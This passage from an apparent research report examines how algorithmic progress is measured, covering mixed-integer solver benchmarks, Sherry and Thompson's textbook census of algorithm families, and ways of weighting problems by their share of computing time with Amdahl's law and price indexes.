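The workshop can't sell half a bookcase, so its problem is really a mixed-integer program. Rounding down to 3 desks and 1 bookcase earns $1,900, but 4 desks and no bookcases earns $2,000. A solver finds this better plan by branching. It starts from the fractional plan and splits the problem in two, one with at most 1 bookcase and the other with at least 2. It solves each smaller problem, called a node, as a linear program, splits again where necessary, and drops any branch that can't beat the best whole-number plan so far. A large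 model may need millions of nodes, so a good solver creates as few as possible.

Companies were paying for such solvers long before the releases that researchers now compare. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes oil companies as significant users of linear programming by about 1960. The first successful uses of mixed-integer programming, later that decade, included planning refinery investments for British Petroleum and choosing which mines the UK's National Coal Board should close.

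For linear programs, Bixby reports that algorithms became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, while machines became 1,600 times faster. The algorithmic speedup averages a factor of about 1.7 a year, compared with 2.0 for Grötschel's single production-planning model. Bixby ran three different methods on each model and kept the fastest time. He concedes that this is debatable, since it assumes the solver always picks the fastest method.

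### Bixby's mixed-integer test

Bixby tested versions of CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on real mixed-integer models from academic and industrial sources. He started with a library of 2,791 models and removed many that were too easy, a few that were too hard, and some duplicates, which left 1,852. Grace's finding that mixed-integer solvers roughly doubled in speed every year rests largely on this test. Hernandez and Brown extended the series with Gurobi, and their doubling time of 13 months over 21 years implies a total speedup of nearly 700,000 times. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar speedup of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015, excluding the effect of faster machines.

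These totals are far larger than others for the same period. Koch and colleagues report a comparison by Andrea Lodi of the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, which found an average speedup of 67.9 times on 1,734 models, or about 1.3 times a year. Lodi also gave results for 1,852 models, the same number as in Bixby's set, with a limit of 30,000 seconds per model. The 1991 version solved 15% of them and the 2007 version solved 67%.

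*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* bases the doubling time on the total time for all the models, counting 30,000 seconds for any that a solver didn't finish. If the 2007 version left a third of the models unfinished, its total time was at least a third of the maximum possible. The total could then have fallen by a factor of three at most over those sixteen years, whereas doubling every 13 months would mean a factor of more than 20,000.

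The published rate must come from another way of combining the results. Most likely, Bixby calculated an average speedup from each version to the next and multiplied these averages together. The product may not match the overall speedup of any single model, because different models may have sped up in different years.

Hernandez and Brown caution that Bixby was running the solver company Gurobi when he did the analysis, so he had an incentive to show large gains. They also note that the time limit understates the gains, because a model that might have taken an old version years to solve is recorded as taking 30,000 seconds.

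### Progress on hard models

Three other studies in the review by Koch and colleagues show how much the rate depends on difficulty. All three compare versions of CPLEX.

| Comparison | Average speedup, all models | Average speedup, hard or large models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, 1997–2001 | 2.3 (1.2 a year) | over 20 (2.1 a year), for models with more than 500,000 constraints |
| Mixed-integer programs, 1997–2002 | 12 (1.6 a year) | 528 (3.5 a year), for models that took the old version over 27 hours |
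| Mixed-integer programs, 2002–2012 | 4.7 (1.2 a year) | up to 79 (1.5 a year), for models that challenged the old version |

Luck can produce some of this difference, as in the SAT competition, because two of the three rows define a hard model by how the old version performed on it. But luck seems unlikely to explain the difference between 12 and 528. A better explanation is that solvers speed up most when they gain a way to avoid branching, and an easy model has few branches to avoid.

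The measured speedup can differ greatly from one model to another. Koch and colleagues compared old solvers on a Pentium III with new solvers on a modern processor. One model took 32 hours and 28,354 nodes with the old combination, but 2.7 seconds and a single node with the new one. That is about 44,000 times faster, of which hardware accounts for a factor of about 20. Another model was solved 33 times faster, but the old and new solvers took roughly the same time on it when run on the same machine.

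Luck also has a surprisingly large effect on mixed-integer solvers. Listing the same constraints in a different order leaves the model mathematically identical but can change its solving time enormously. Koch and colleagues shuffled each model ten times and found that this variability had roughly halved in the new solvers when run on one processor core. This improvement is useful to customers, but speedup figures don't include it.

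### Models that old solvers could not finish

Koch and colleagues found that software improvements from 2001 to 2020 sped up solvers by a factor of 9 on linear programs and 50 on mixed-integer programs. These figures cover only models that both generations of solver could finish within 24 hours. That included 56 of the 60 linear programs but only 105 of the 339 mixed-integer programs, so the factor of 50 describes only the easier mixed-integer models, less than a third of the sample.

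Much of the progress was on models that the old solvers could not finish. The researchers used MIPLIB 2017, a public library for testing solvers. Gleixner, Hendel and colleagues (2019), in *MIPLIB 2017*, describe cutting 5,721 candidates to 1,065 and choosing 240 of those for benchmarks. For 149 of the 240, no old solver could finish within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers finished 123 of these in under ten minutes.

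To include those models in an average, one has to assign a time to the old solver's failure. The usual convention is to record the time limit itself. Some researchers add a penalty and record 10 or 100 times the limit. Koch and colleagues tried several combinations on the 240 models, with these apparent speedups:

| Time limit | Limit recorded | 10 times the limit | 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
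| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

Every cell uses the same solvers and models, yet the figures over twenty years range from about 20% to about 57% a year. The researchers note that results with a penalty aren't really speedups, and that one can get any number by choosing the models and the time limit. They prefer to report the factor of 50 and the share of newly solvable models separately. That is sound, but a forecaster who uses only the factor of 50 will miss most of the progress.

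Excluding very easy or very hard models also changes the result. Koch and colleagues left out 19 mixed-integer models that both generations of solvers solved too quickly to time properly. They say that a stricter threshold for "too easy" would have raised the measured speedup, because easy models improve least. They also left out twelve models that even the new solvers couldn't solve in six hours, some of which come from a 2003 edition of the library and remained unsolved despite substantial effort. Including these twelve would lower the share of models counted as having become solvable.

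A model's measured progress also depends on when it enters the sample. According to Koch and colleagues, a model typically first goes from unsolvable to solved, almost always because of a better algorithm. Solving it then gets steadily faster through both software and hardware. Once it is easy, only hardware makes solving it faster. In 2008, no solver could solve a newly published linear program with 29 million variables. A year later CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and by about 2020 it took 16.5 hours on a large computer. The measured speedup of 200 leaves out the step from unsolvable to solved, which the researchers call infinite progress.

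Collections of models are biased in two opposing ways. People usually contribute a model because it was difficult, and solvers improve most on difficult models. But engineers also avoid writing models that current solvers can't handle, so collections contain too few of the problems that would show the next large gain. Koch and colleagues mention both effects but don't estimate which is larger. They also observe that each new algorithmic idea helps a smaller and smaller subset of models. If that continues, the average improvement will depend even more on which models are in the set.

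### Public benchmarks after the vendors left

Companies can also tune their solvers to a fixed public test set. Koch and colleagues acknowledge considerable tuning on the 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, which may exaggerate the progress of newer solvers. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) makes the same point in defence of CPLEX, whose results on MIPLIB 2017 had looked weak.

For many years Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, ran the best-known independent comparisons of optimization software. His *Benchmarking Optimization Software* credits them with increasing transparency and competition, and remarks that developers use the results for advertising. Most of the leading companies have now left. His web page, *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, traces the departures to an action by Gurobi at a professional meeting in 2018, after which IBM, which owns CPLEX,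 and FICO, which owns Xpress, demanded that he remove their results. Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, and Alibaba's solver MindOpt followed that December.

Gurobi said that many of the test sets were the wrong size by current standards. It also said that checking solutions and detecting over-tuning, especially now that developers can tune solvers with machine learning, took more time and resources than the administrators had. These are reasonable objections to a small fixed benchmark, though Gurobi sells solvers and so has a commercial interest in how people compare them.

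The departures make progress harder to measure. If the fastest solver leaves, the best public time gets worse even though no software has changed. Newer solvers then dominate the record, and some of their improvement is catching up, as it was for Stockfish 3. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* describes the rise of several Chinese solvers launched since 2019 as remarkably rapid, with some among the top performers in Mittelmann's tests. Their rise doesn't show how fast the best solver available to a customer has improved.

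Graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once, further complicate the measurement. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading linear or mixed-integer solver that used them. In July 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cited their growing use in linear programming as a sign of continuing progress. Mittelmann's 2025 tests include one for linear programs that is open to GPU methods. In March 2026, GAMS's *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark* compared solvers, including NVIDIA's open-source GPU solver cuOpt, on 233 models from MIPLIB 2017. It describes rapid recent advances in GPU methods, but says that commercial vendors of mixed-integer solvers have so far stayed out of this development.

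These results don't simply extend the older series. Fichte and colleagues ran old and new SAT solvers on both old and new machines, but nobody can do the same with old solvers and GPU methods.

The required answer has also changed. The GAMS benchmark scores how quickly a solver finds good plans, whereas Bixby and Koch timed how long it took to find the best plan and prove it was the best. Mittelmann's GPU-friendly test accepts a kind of solution that often needs further processing before a mixed-integer solver can branch from it. Bixby wrote in 2012 that most linear programs solved from scratch are the first step in solving a mixed-integer program, and that the extra processing is hard to spread over many processors. A large GPU speedup on the test may therefore be much smaller for the customer.

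## Problems chosen because textbooks treat them as important

Competitions and old software provide data only on problems whose running times somebody recorded. Sherry and Thompson wanted a broader sample, so they took problems from textbooks and compared the algorithms on paper, by the number of steps each one needs. A problem could enter their sample even if nobody had timed a program for it or its algorithms had never improved.

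### From university courses to 113 families

Sherry and Thompson started with the coursework of 20 leading university computer science programmes and kept the eleven subfields that the syllabuses had most in common: combinatorics, statistics and machine learning, cryptography, numerical analysis, databases, operating systems, computer networks, robotics, signal processing, computer graphics and bioinformatics.

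They chose one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s. That would make 66 books, but some subfields, such as bioinformatics, had no textbooks in the early decades, so they ended up with 57. They looked for books that research papers, Wikipedia or other textbooks cited often. For recent books, which had too few citations, they also used reviews on Amazon and similar sites.

The researchers used the chapters, subheadings and indexes of the 57 textbooks to identify which problems the textbook authors considered important. They call a problem and the algorithms that solve it a family. The family for comparison sorting, which puts a list in order by comparing its items, has 18 algorithms. They required at least one research paper on each problem, to exclude those used only as teaching exercises, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

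This left 113 families with about eight algorithms each, drawn from the textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Only 163 of these algorithms, or 1.44 per family, met Sherry and Thompson's definition of an improvement on the first algorithm in the family.

### How the number of steps grows

Asymptotic complexity describes how an algorithm's work grows as its input gets larger. An algorithm that compares every item in a list of n items with every other item needs roughly n²/2 comparisons. Computer scientists call this O(n²) and drop the half, because doubling the list quadruples the work with or without it. They also drop smaller terms, so 0.5(n² + n) is also O(n²).

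The growth rate hardly matters on small inputs but is the most important factor on large ones. The table shows how long a computer performing a billion steps per second would take.

| Steps needed | n = 1 thousand | n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 microsecond | 1 millisecond |
| n log n | 10 microseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| n² | 1 millisecond | 17 minutes |
| n³ | 1 second | 32 years |
| 2ⁿ | longer than the age of the universe | longer still |

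The logarithm here is to base 2, so log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. The first four rows are polynomial, meaning the steps grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and the last is exponential. In *Speed Thrills*, Moffat and Hawking (2026) recommend showing students the difference live on a laptop, using two problems where a series of better algorithms cuts the running time from an estimated span of days or even years to a few seconds.

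Sherry and Thompson measure algorithms by worst-case complexity, the most steps an algorithm could take on any input of a given size. Researchers report this measure more often than any other, and it requires no assumption about which inputs are typical. A new algorithm counts as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case growth rate.

### From a speedup to a yearly rate

The maximum-subarray problem, which has uses in genetics, is to find which run of neighbouring numbers in a list has the largest sum. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, −6, 1, the best run is 4, −1, 2, which adds up to 5.

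The obvious method tries every start and end point and adds up the numbers in between, which takes about n³ steps. Reusing the previous sum each time the run gets one number longer reduces this to n². Kadane's algorithm needs only one pass through the list. At each position it finds the best sum of a run ending there, which is the larger of the current number alone and that number plus the best sum for the previous position. For the list above, these sums are 3, −2, 4, 3, 5, −1 and 1, and the largest is 5.

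Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)*, a page in the project's public database, dates the n³ and n² methods to 1977, an n log n method to 1978 and Kadane's to 1982. Sherry and Thompson turn such a history into a yearly rate as one would for timed programs, except that they count operations for an input of size n and subtract 1 to get a percentage:

yearly rate = (old operations(n) / new operations(n))^(1/t) − 1

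For a list of one million numbers, the old method needs 10^18 operations and the new one needs 10^6, an improvement by a factor of 10^12, or one trillion. The yearly rate depends on the number of years over which this improvement is spread. Over the 5 years from 1977 to 1982, the rate is about 25,000% a year. Over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, the last year in the data, it is 93% a year.

Sherry and Thompson don't give the end year for t. They specify only that years before 1940 don't count, so that an algorithm from ancient Greece doesn't get a rate of almost zero. The longer period fits their results better. They say the families that improved by more than 1,000% a year went from exponential to polynomial time. Maximum subarray was polynomial from the start, but with t = 5 its improvement rate would be far above 1,000% a year. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li,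 Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, also defines t as the years since the first algorithm.

The choice of t matters most for problems whose algorithms improved quickly and then stopped improving. A short t measures how fast progress was while it lasted, but a long t also includes the decades without progress, which seems more useful to a forecaster who doesn't know when the next improvement will come.

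The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting algorithm. The first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method, and Ulf Grenander, the mathematician who posed this problem, improved on his own almost immediately. At n = 1 million, that step alone is a millionfold speedup. Starting from his n² method instead lowers the annual rate of improvement over 42 years from 93% to 39%. Some of the other progress in the sample may likewise be over methods that nobody would have used for long.

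### Half the families barely improved

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year.

Matrix chain multiplication is one of the problems whose algorithms improved quickly. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the way one groups the multiplications in a chain of matrices changes the amount of work without changing the result. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, gives an example with three matrices where one grouping takes 432 operations and another takes 280. Checking every grouping takes exponential time as the chain gets longer. An algorithm from 1973 found the best grouping of n matrices in n³ steps, and another from the early 1980s found it in n log n.

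An average over all families would be almost meaningless with such cases in it. Going from 2ⁿ to n³ steps at n = 1,000 is a speedup of about 10^292, or 700,000 times a year over fifty years. If 14% of families had improved like that and the rest not at all, the geometric mean would still be more than six times a year. Sherry and Thompson instead report the median family and the share of families that improved faster than hardware:

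| Input size n | Share improving faster than hardware | Median family's yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Sherry and Thompson measure hardware progress by the growth in scores on SPECInt, a standard test of processor speed, between 1978 and 2017. In an earlier draft, they put the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or about 32% a year.

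The median is sensitive to which problems the textbooks include, because nearly half the families are stagnant and the middle family is only just outside that group. If the textbooks had included about ten more stagnant problems, the median would probably have been close to zero.

Hardware also improved fairly smoothly, whereas algorithms improved in rare, large steps. Most families went decades without any change, so a median rate of 15% a year doesn't mean that a typical problem got 15% easier each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites the census for its "extreme heterogeneity", which is probably the safest finding to take from it.

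### Why input size matters as much as the choice of problems

All three rows of the table cover the same problems and discoveries. They differ only in the assumed input size, and increasing that size raises the share of families that improved faster than hardware from 18% to 43%.

Nearest-neighbour search, which finds the item in a collection most similar to a given one, shows why. Its measured speedup is 15 for a collection of 100 items and about 4 million for a collection of 100 million. These figures match a change from n steps to log n, which reduces 100 steps to about 7 and 100 million steps to about 27. The rate of improvement for maximum subarray also rises with input size, averaging 39% a year over 42 years for a thousand numbers, 93% for a million and 168% for a billion.

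Switching between textbook lists of problems had a much smaller effect. The earlier draft had 128 families instead of the published version's 113. The shares of families that improved faster than hardware were 17%, 30% and 45% in the draft, and the medians were the same as in the published version. This suggests that the results don't depend much on how Sherry and Thompson grouped the problems. But both lists came from 57 textbooks, so we can't tell from this comparison what a list from another source would give.

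The meaning of "size" is also a choice. In the draft, a matrix of size one million has a million rows and a million columns, but in the published version it has a million entries, in a thousand rows and a thousand columns.

A forecast should presumably use the problem sizes that people actually run, which the census doesn't measure. A size of a billion is often unrealistic. If a new algorithm cuts the number of steps from n³ to n², the formula gives a billionfold speedup at that size, but the new algorithm would still take 32 years at a billion steps per second. Sherry and Thompson seem to give full credit for such improvements, although they give none for replacing one exponential algorithm with another, on the grounds that the task was "too large to do" before and after.

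Memory can also be the limit. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* that 12% of families need working memory that grows at least as fast as n². For such a problem, an input of about 64,000 items fills 32 GB.

### What the textbook sample leaves out

Sherry and Thompson count only exact algorithms, which guarantee the best or correct answer. They leave out approximate answers and heuristics, methods that usually work well but have no guarantee. They also exclude problems that have no exact answer even in theory, such as finding the edges of objects in a photograph.

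The travelling-salesman problem shows how much practical progress Sherry and Thompson's rule can miss. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, and every known exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. By their rule, algorithms for the problem have therefore not improved. Yet researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 stops exactly. According to Li and colleagues, the solution took 136 years of processor time and special analysis of that instance.

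Faster performance on typical inputs doesn't count either. Linear programming is among the 113 families, but better implementations of the simplex method, like those in Bixby's test, don't change its worst-case growth rate. SAT and mixed-integer programming, whose solvers have some of the best speed records, aren't in Liu's list of the families.

Several other kinds of improvement are missing:

- Spreading the same work over many processors gives an answer sooner, but the total number of steps stays the same.
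- Using less memory doesn't count unless it also reduces the number of steps.
- Algorithms that companies keep secret don't appear in textbooks or papers.
- Sherry and Thompson left out quantum algorithms because suitable hardware was not yet available.

Most of these exclusions lower the measured rate, because they remove gains that users would notice. Parallel computing is different because it doesn't reduce the computation needed, so it isn't algorithmic progress in the strict sense.

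### Algorithms that are faster only on paper

Asymptotic complexity can also overstate progress. Suppose an old algorithm takes n² steps and a new one takes 1,000,000 × n. The new one has the lower growth rate, but it is slower whenever n is below one million. At n = 1,000, it is a thousand times slower. O notation leaves out the factor of 1,000,000, which is called the leading constant.

Fast matrix multiplication is the best-known real case. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors need fewer steps than earlier methods on sufficiently large matrices. But these algorithms have such large leading constants that Sherry and Thompson know of no implementations.

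They therefore tested whether later algorithms tend to have larger constants. Only 11% of the papers reported the number of steps, so they worked out many of the missing counts from pseudocode, the informal code researchers use to describe algorithms. Counting sort, for example, is O(n), but its pseudocode passes through the data four times, so they counted 4n steps.

They obtained the constants for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. Including the constants left the improvements nearly the same size. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants shrank by 28% on average.

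This is good evidence that inflated constants are uncommon among the algorithms Sherry and Thompson could check. They acknowledge that the remaining 35% of families may be worse, because a complicated algorithm is harder to analyse and more likely to have a large constant. The test also counts steps rather than running time, and Rome and colleagues point out that for many problems running time depends mostly on how often the program accesses memory.

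### Stagnant problems that had already reached their limit

Improvements in the sample peaked in the 1970s, when about a third of the known algorithm families improved. In the 2010s only 7% did. Progress on a problem can stop because researchers lost interest or because no better algorithm exists. Emily Liu, then a master's student at MIT, looked for proofs that the best known algorithms were already optimal.

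A lower-bound proof shows that no algorithm for a problem can take fewer than a certain number of steps. For example, three items can be in six orders, and each comparison has two possible outcomes. Two comparisons can distinguish only four orders, so sorting three items takes at least three comparisons in the worst case. The same argument for n items gives a lower bound of about n log n comparisons. Merge sort, which sorts small parts of a list and then combines them, reaches this bound up to a constant factor.

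Liu found matching bounds for 64% of the 113 families and nearly matching bounds for another 15%. In 2026, Li and colleagues put the share of families with optimal algorithms lower, at around half, citing Liu's thesis and a later working paper.

An algorithm counted as optimal here can still be slow. Liu includes problems like travelling salesman, for which mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. In 22 of the families, both the best known algorithm and the lower bound are exponential. Heuristics or better average performance could still bring a lot of practical progress on these problems.

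In other cases the lack of progress was real but unavoidable. Sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare DNA, means finding the fewest single-character edits that turn one string into another. An n² algorithm was known by 1968. In 2015 researchers showed, assuming a widely believed conjecture, that it was essentially the best possible. Anyone measuring progress on the problem during the almost fifty years in between would have seen stagnation, but nobody could have improved the algorithm much.

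Liu cautions that problems in textbooks are likely to be unusually well studied, so researchers may have exhausted the possible gains on them sooner than on less familiar problems. If so, the recent lack of progress on textbook problems is a poor guide to newer problems, even if the whole history of progress on textbook problems is informative.

### Follow-up studies on memory, parallel computing and approximation

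Rome and colleagues repeated the census for memory, after adding five families to clear up ambiguities in the old list. They counted only working memory, which excludes the space for the input and output. In nearly 80% of the 118 families, memory use had not improved asymptotically since the first algorithm.

Memory use often had little room to improve, because 84% of the problems now need working memory that grows no faster than the input. Where it did improve, it improved faster than the access speed of memory chips, which rose by only 3% a year after 2000. In 17% of the families, programmers now have to choose between the fastest algorithm and one that uses less memory. Maximum subarray briefly had this trade-off, because the 1978 method was faster than its predecessors but needed slightly more memory. Kadane's algorithm then ended the trade-off by improving both speed and memory use.

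Tontici (2024) found in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms* that, since the 1980s, more problems had improvements in their parallel algorithms than in their sequential ones. Algorithm Wiki lists a 1995 parallel algorithm for maximum subarray that takes log n time. It came thirteen years after the last improvement that Sherry and Thompson count. According to Li and colleagues, the typical gain from parallel algorithms ranges from 10 or 100 times on a personal computer to about a million times on a supercomputer. Much of this gain depends on having more processors, so a forecaster who also counts hardware growth could easily count the same gain twice.

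Approximation is probably the most important gap. Li and colleagues examined 332 approximation algorithms for the same 118 problems and found significant asymptotic gains for about 20% of the problems. Only 28 of the problems had relevant approximation algorithms. Some of the others have yes-or-no answers, which can't be approximated.

Some of the gains were very large. One approximation algorithm for the travelling-salesman problem takes n³ steps, guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and can handle 100,000 stops in minutes. Overall, approximation made between a quarter and a third of the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time and raised the share of problems with linear-time algorithms from 35% to 43%.

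Li and colleagues also report yearly rates, which they calculate by comparing the best approximate algorithm with the best exact one and spreading the difference over the years since the problem's first algorithm. These rates measure what people gain by accepting an approximate answer, rather than how fast approximation algorithms have improved. On this measure, 85 to 90% of problems show no noticeable speedup, and input size makes little difference.

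The 20% figure probably understates the practical value of approximation, because the study includes only algorithms with a proven limit on their error. It excludes heuristics that find excellent routes but have no such guarantee.

The same group has also studied data structures, which are ways of storing data so that a program can search or change it quickly. According to Algorithm Wiki's *Research* page, a thesis by Jeffrey Li found that large improvements in data structures have also been slowly declining.

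### Taught problems and used problems

The main strength of the textbook sample is that it includes families that barely improved, many of which a collection of competition results or impressive examples would probably have missed. The older textbooks are especially valuable, because an author in the 1960s couldn't know which problems would improve over the next fifty years. This comes close to Grace's ideal of choosing what to measure before the results are known.

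Writers of newer textbooks knew which problems had seen progress. They may also prefer problems with a series of steadily better algorithms, since these are good for teaching. Moffat and Hawking choose their classroom examples for this reason. If textbook writers do the same, the sample leans towards problems with fast progress. Sherry and Thompson could check this by comparing problems from early textbooks with those that appear only in later ones.

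A problem's place in a textbook is also weak evidence of how much computing it uses, and the census ignores that amount by giving every family equal weight. Liu's list includes the n-queens puzzle, in which queens must be placed on a chessboard so that none attacks another. It has the same weight as linear programming, which companies have paid to solve for decades. Self-balancing trees, a way to keep data in order, count as four families, one each for creating a tree, inserting an item, deleting one and searching. So if 30% of families improved faster than hardware, those families don't necessarily account for 30% of the world's computing.

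Most of machine learning is missing too, even though one of the eleven subfields covers it and statistics. Its methods rarely guarantee an exact answer, so most don't qualify for inclusion. Liu's list has a few related problems, such as nearest-neighbour search and a method for recommending products, but no entry for training neural networks. Sherry and Thompson suggest that better algorithms have been particularly important in machine learning because its datasets are large. They may be right, but their evidence is how exact algorithms scale with input size, and almost none of those algorithms train a model.

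## Choosing and weighting problems by economic importance

Sherry and Thompson give every problem equal weight. That may suit a study of computer science as a subject, but it doesn't let a company predict how fast its computing bill will fall, or a forecaster predict how much more work the world's computers will do. For those purposes, it seems better to choose economically important problems and give the most important ones the most weight. This is hard because economic importance has several meanings, and companies publish little of the data needed to measure any of them.

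### Three meanings of importance

The easiest kind of importance to measure is compute share, the fraction of all computing time, or of spending on it, that goes to one algorithmic problem. Importance could also mean the value of the output to its users, or the value of a further speedup, which is how much people would gain if a new algorithm gave them the same output with less computation.

A program's output can be valuable even when making the program faster is not. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, a programmer's essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a company whose recommendation algorithm gave great results but took about a second to run. The programmer rewrote it in C, a language that compiles to fast machine code, and the time fell below 10 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. The recommendations were as valuable as before, but another hundredfold speedup would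 have been worth almost nothing to those users.

A problem can also matter a great deal while using hardly any computing time. Google's data centres use a scheduler called Borg to assign jobs to machines. Borg ranks the available machines using a short formula that takes only a few arithmetic operations to evaluate. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that a better formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A researcher who chose problems by their share of computing time would probably never have looked at this formula.

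In the usual case, where a faster algorithm only shortens its own running time, compute share does limit the saving. Suppose a problem takes a fraction p of all computing time and its algorithm becomes s times faster. The whole workload then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

which engineers call Amdahl's law. For a problem with a share of 5%, even an infinitely fast algorithm speeds up the whole workload by a factor of only 1.05. The law assumes that people go on running the same workload, so it leaves out anything new they do because the problem has become cheap.

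### Where the computing time goes

The best public data on compute shares comes from Google. *Efficiency in warehouse-scale computers* (Kanev 2016) reports measurements from more than 20,000 Google machines over three years, as they ran thousands of applications. The applications were extremely diverse but shared many low-level tasks, such as reserving memory, compressing data, and serializing it (turning it into a string of bytes that another machine can read). Kanev calls these tasks the "datacenter tax" and found that they took almost 30% of all processor cycles.

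Google's databases spend even more of their time on such chores. Gonzalez, Kolli and colleagues, in *Profiling Hyperscale Big Data Processing*, studied three of the company's data platforms, which together use more than 10% of the processor cycles in its data centres. On a representative day in 2022, the platforms' processors spent their time as follows:

| Kind of work | Share of processor cycles |
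|---|---|
| Core work, such as sorting and joining tables | 18–36% |
| Datacenter tax, such as compression and serialization | 32–40% |
| System overheads, such as networking and the operating system | 32–42% |

A database textbook would mostly teach the core work. If sorting and joining took no processor time, the processors would get through the same workload at most about 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Gonzalez and colleagues found no single dominant function, so a sample weighted by Google's processor time would have to include many small tasks.

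A survey of processor cycles leaves out about half of the time a query takes. On average, queries spent 48% of their time computing, 30% waiting for storage and 22% waiting for other machines. An algorithm that reduces the waiting could help users more than a faster sort, but the survey would not measure that benefit.

Computing for science is more concentrated. The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) runs supercomputers for researchers funded by the US Department of Energy. *NERSC-10 Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2020) found that ten programs made up half of NERSC's workload in 2018, while more than 600 of the less-used programs made up 16%. The most used program, VASP, which simulates materials using quantum mechanics, took 19.8% of the computing time.

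These shares depend heavily on which computing centre is measured. VASP had a 36.6% share in a month of logs from part of Triolith, a Swedish supercomputer, according to the centre that ran it (NSC, 2014). Gromacs, which simulates the motion of molecules, had 10% there but 0.9% at NERSC.

Programs also don't correspond one-to-one with algorithmic problems. VASP, Espresso and cp2k, which together took 23.5% of the computing time at NERSC, all use density functional theory, a way of approximating how electrons behave. Austin and colleagues regrouped the fifty largest programs by the algorithms they use and concluded that a few benchmarks could represent much of the workload. This suggests that building a weighted sample could be practical, at least for scientific computing.

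### Adding AI to the weights

Most of this data is not very informative about AI. The main machine-learning packages accounted for less than 0.3% of the NERSC workload in 2017. The Google profiles cover ordinary processors, but companies mostly run large AI models on specialised chips. Newer work on the datacenter tax still relies on the old numbers. *Offloading Data Center Tax* (2025), for example, takes its 25–30% figure from earlier research.

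Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much the weights have changed. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency, puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours, 17% more than the year before. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. Enlit World, an energy-industry publication, reports the agency's projection that AI-focused centres will triple their consumption to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030. That implies they used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly a third of the total.

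The weights will probably keep changing. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) projects that electricity use will grow by 30% a year for servers with specialised chips, mainly because of AI, and by 9% a year for conventional servers. At those rates, the ratio between the two doubles in about four years. Weights from 2022 would already be badly out of date.

None of these figures breaks AI computing down by algorithmic problem, such as training a model, answering users' questions or preparing data. A detailed profile from one leading developer would help, but it might not be representative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

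### Turning shares into one number

Suppose a researcher did have good compute shares. The next step is to combine the speedups of the individual problems into an overall figure, and the choice of average can matter more than any of the measurements. Take three problems that together use 100 hours of computing time:

| Problem | Hours with old algorithm | Speedup | Hours with new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
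| A | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Total | 100 | | 65.02 |

The plain mean of the three speedups is (1 + 2 + 1,000)/3, or 334. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 1,000, is 12.6. Neither uses the compute shares. But the same workload now takes 65.02 hours instead of 100, so the speedup that a customer would notice is

1 / (0.5/1 + 0.3/2 + 0.2/1,000) = 1.54.

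Problem A, which didn't improve at all, now takes up most of the time and limits the overall speedup. Even if C took no time, the overall speedup would still be 1.54 to two decimal places. If C had sped up by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000, the overall speedup would be 1.49. But if A had sped up by a factor of only 1.5, it would rise to 2.07.

Careful measurement is therefore most useful for problems that make up a large share of a workload and on which progress is slow. Even a small error on one of these can noticeably change the estimated cost of the workload, while a 100-fold error in the largest speedup in the sample hardly affects it. People are also least likely to have kept records of progress on these large, slowly improving problems.

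### Old baskets and new baskets

People rarely keep running the same workload, though. Suppose that once C is faster, they use it 1,000 times as much, while their use of A and B stays the same. The new workload takes 50 + 15 + 20 = 85 hours with the new algorithms and would have taken 50 + 30 + 20,000 = 20,080 hours with the old ones, a speedup of about 236.

Economists face the same choice when they measure inflation. A price index compares the cost of a fixed basket of goods at two dates. An old-basket (Laspeyres) index uses the quantities people bought at the earlier date, and a new-basket (Paasche) index uses the quantities from the later date. Here the "price" of a problem is the computation needed to solve one instance. Prices fell by 35% on the old-basket index and by 99.6% on the new-basket index. If the change took ten years, the algorithms sped up by about 4% a year on the first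 index and 73% a year on the second, although both indexes cover the same three problems and the same algorithms.

Both can be written in terms of compute shares. If w is a problem's share of computing time before the change, v its share afterwards, and s its speedup, then

old-basket speedup = 1 / (w₁/s₁ + w₂/s₂ + w₃/s₃)

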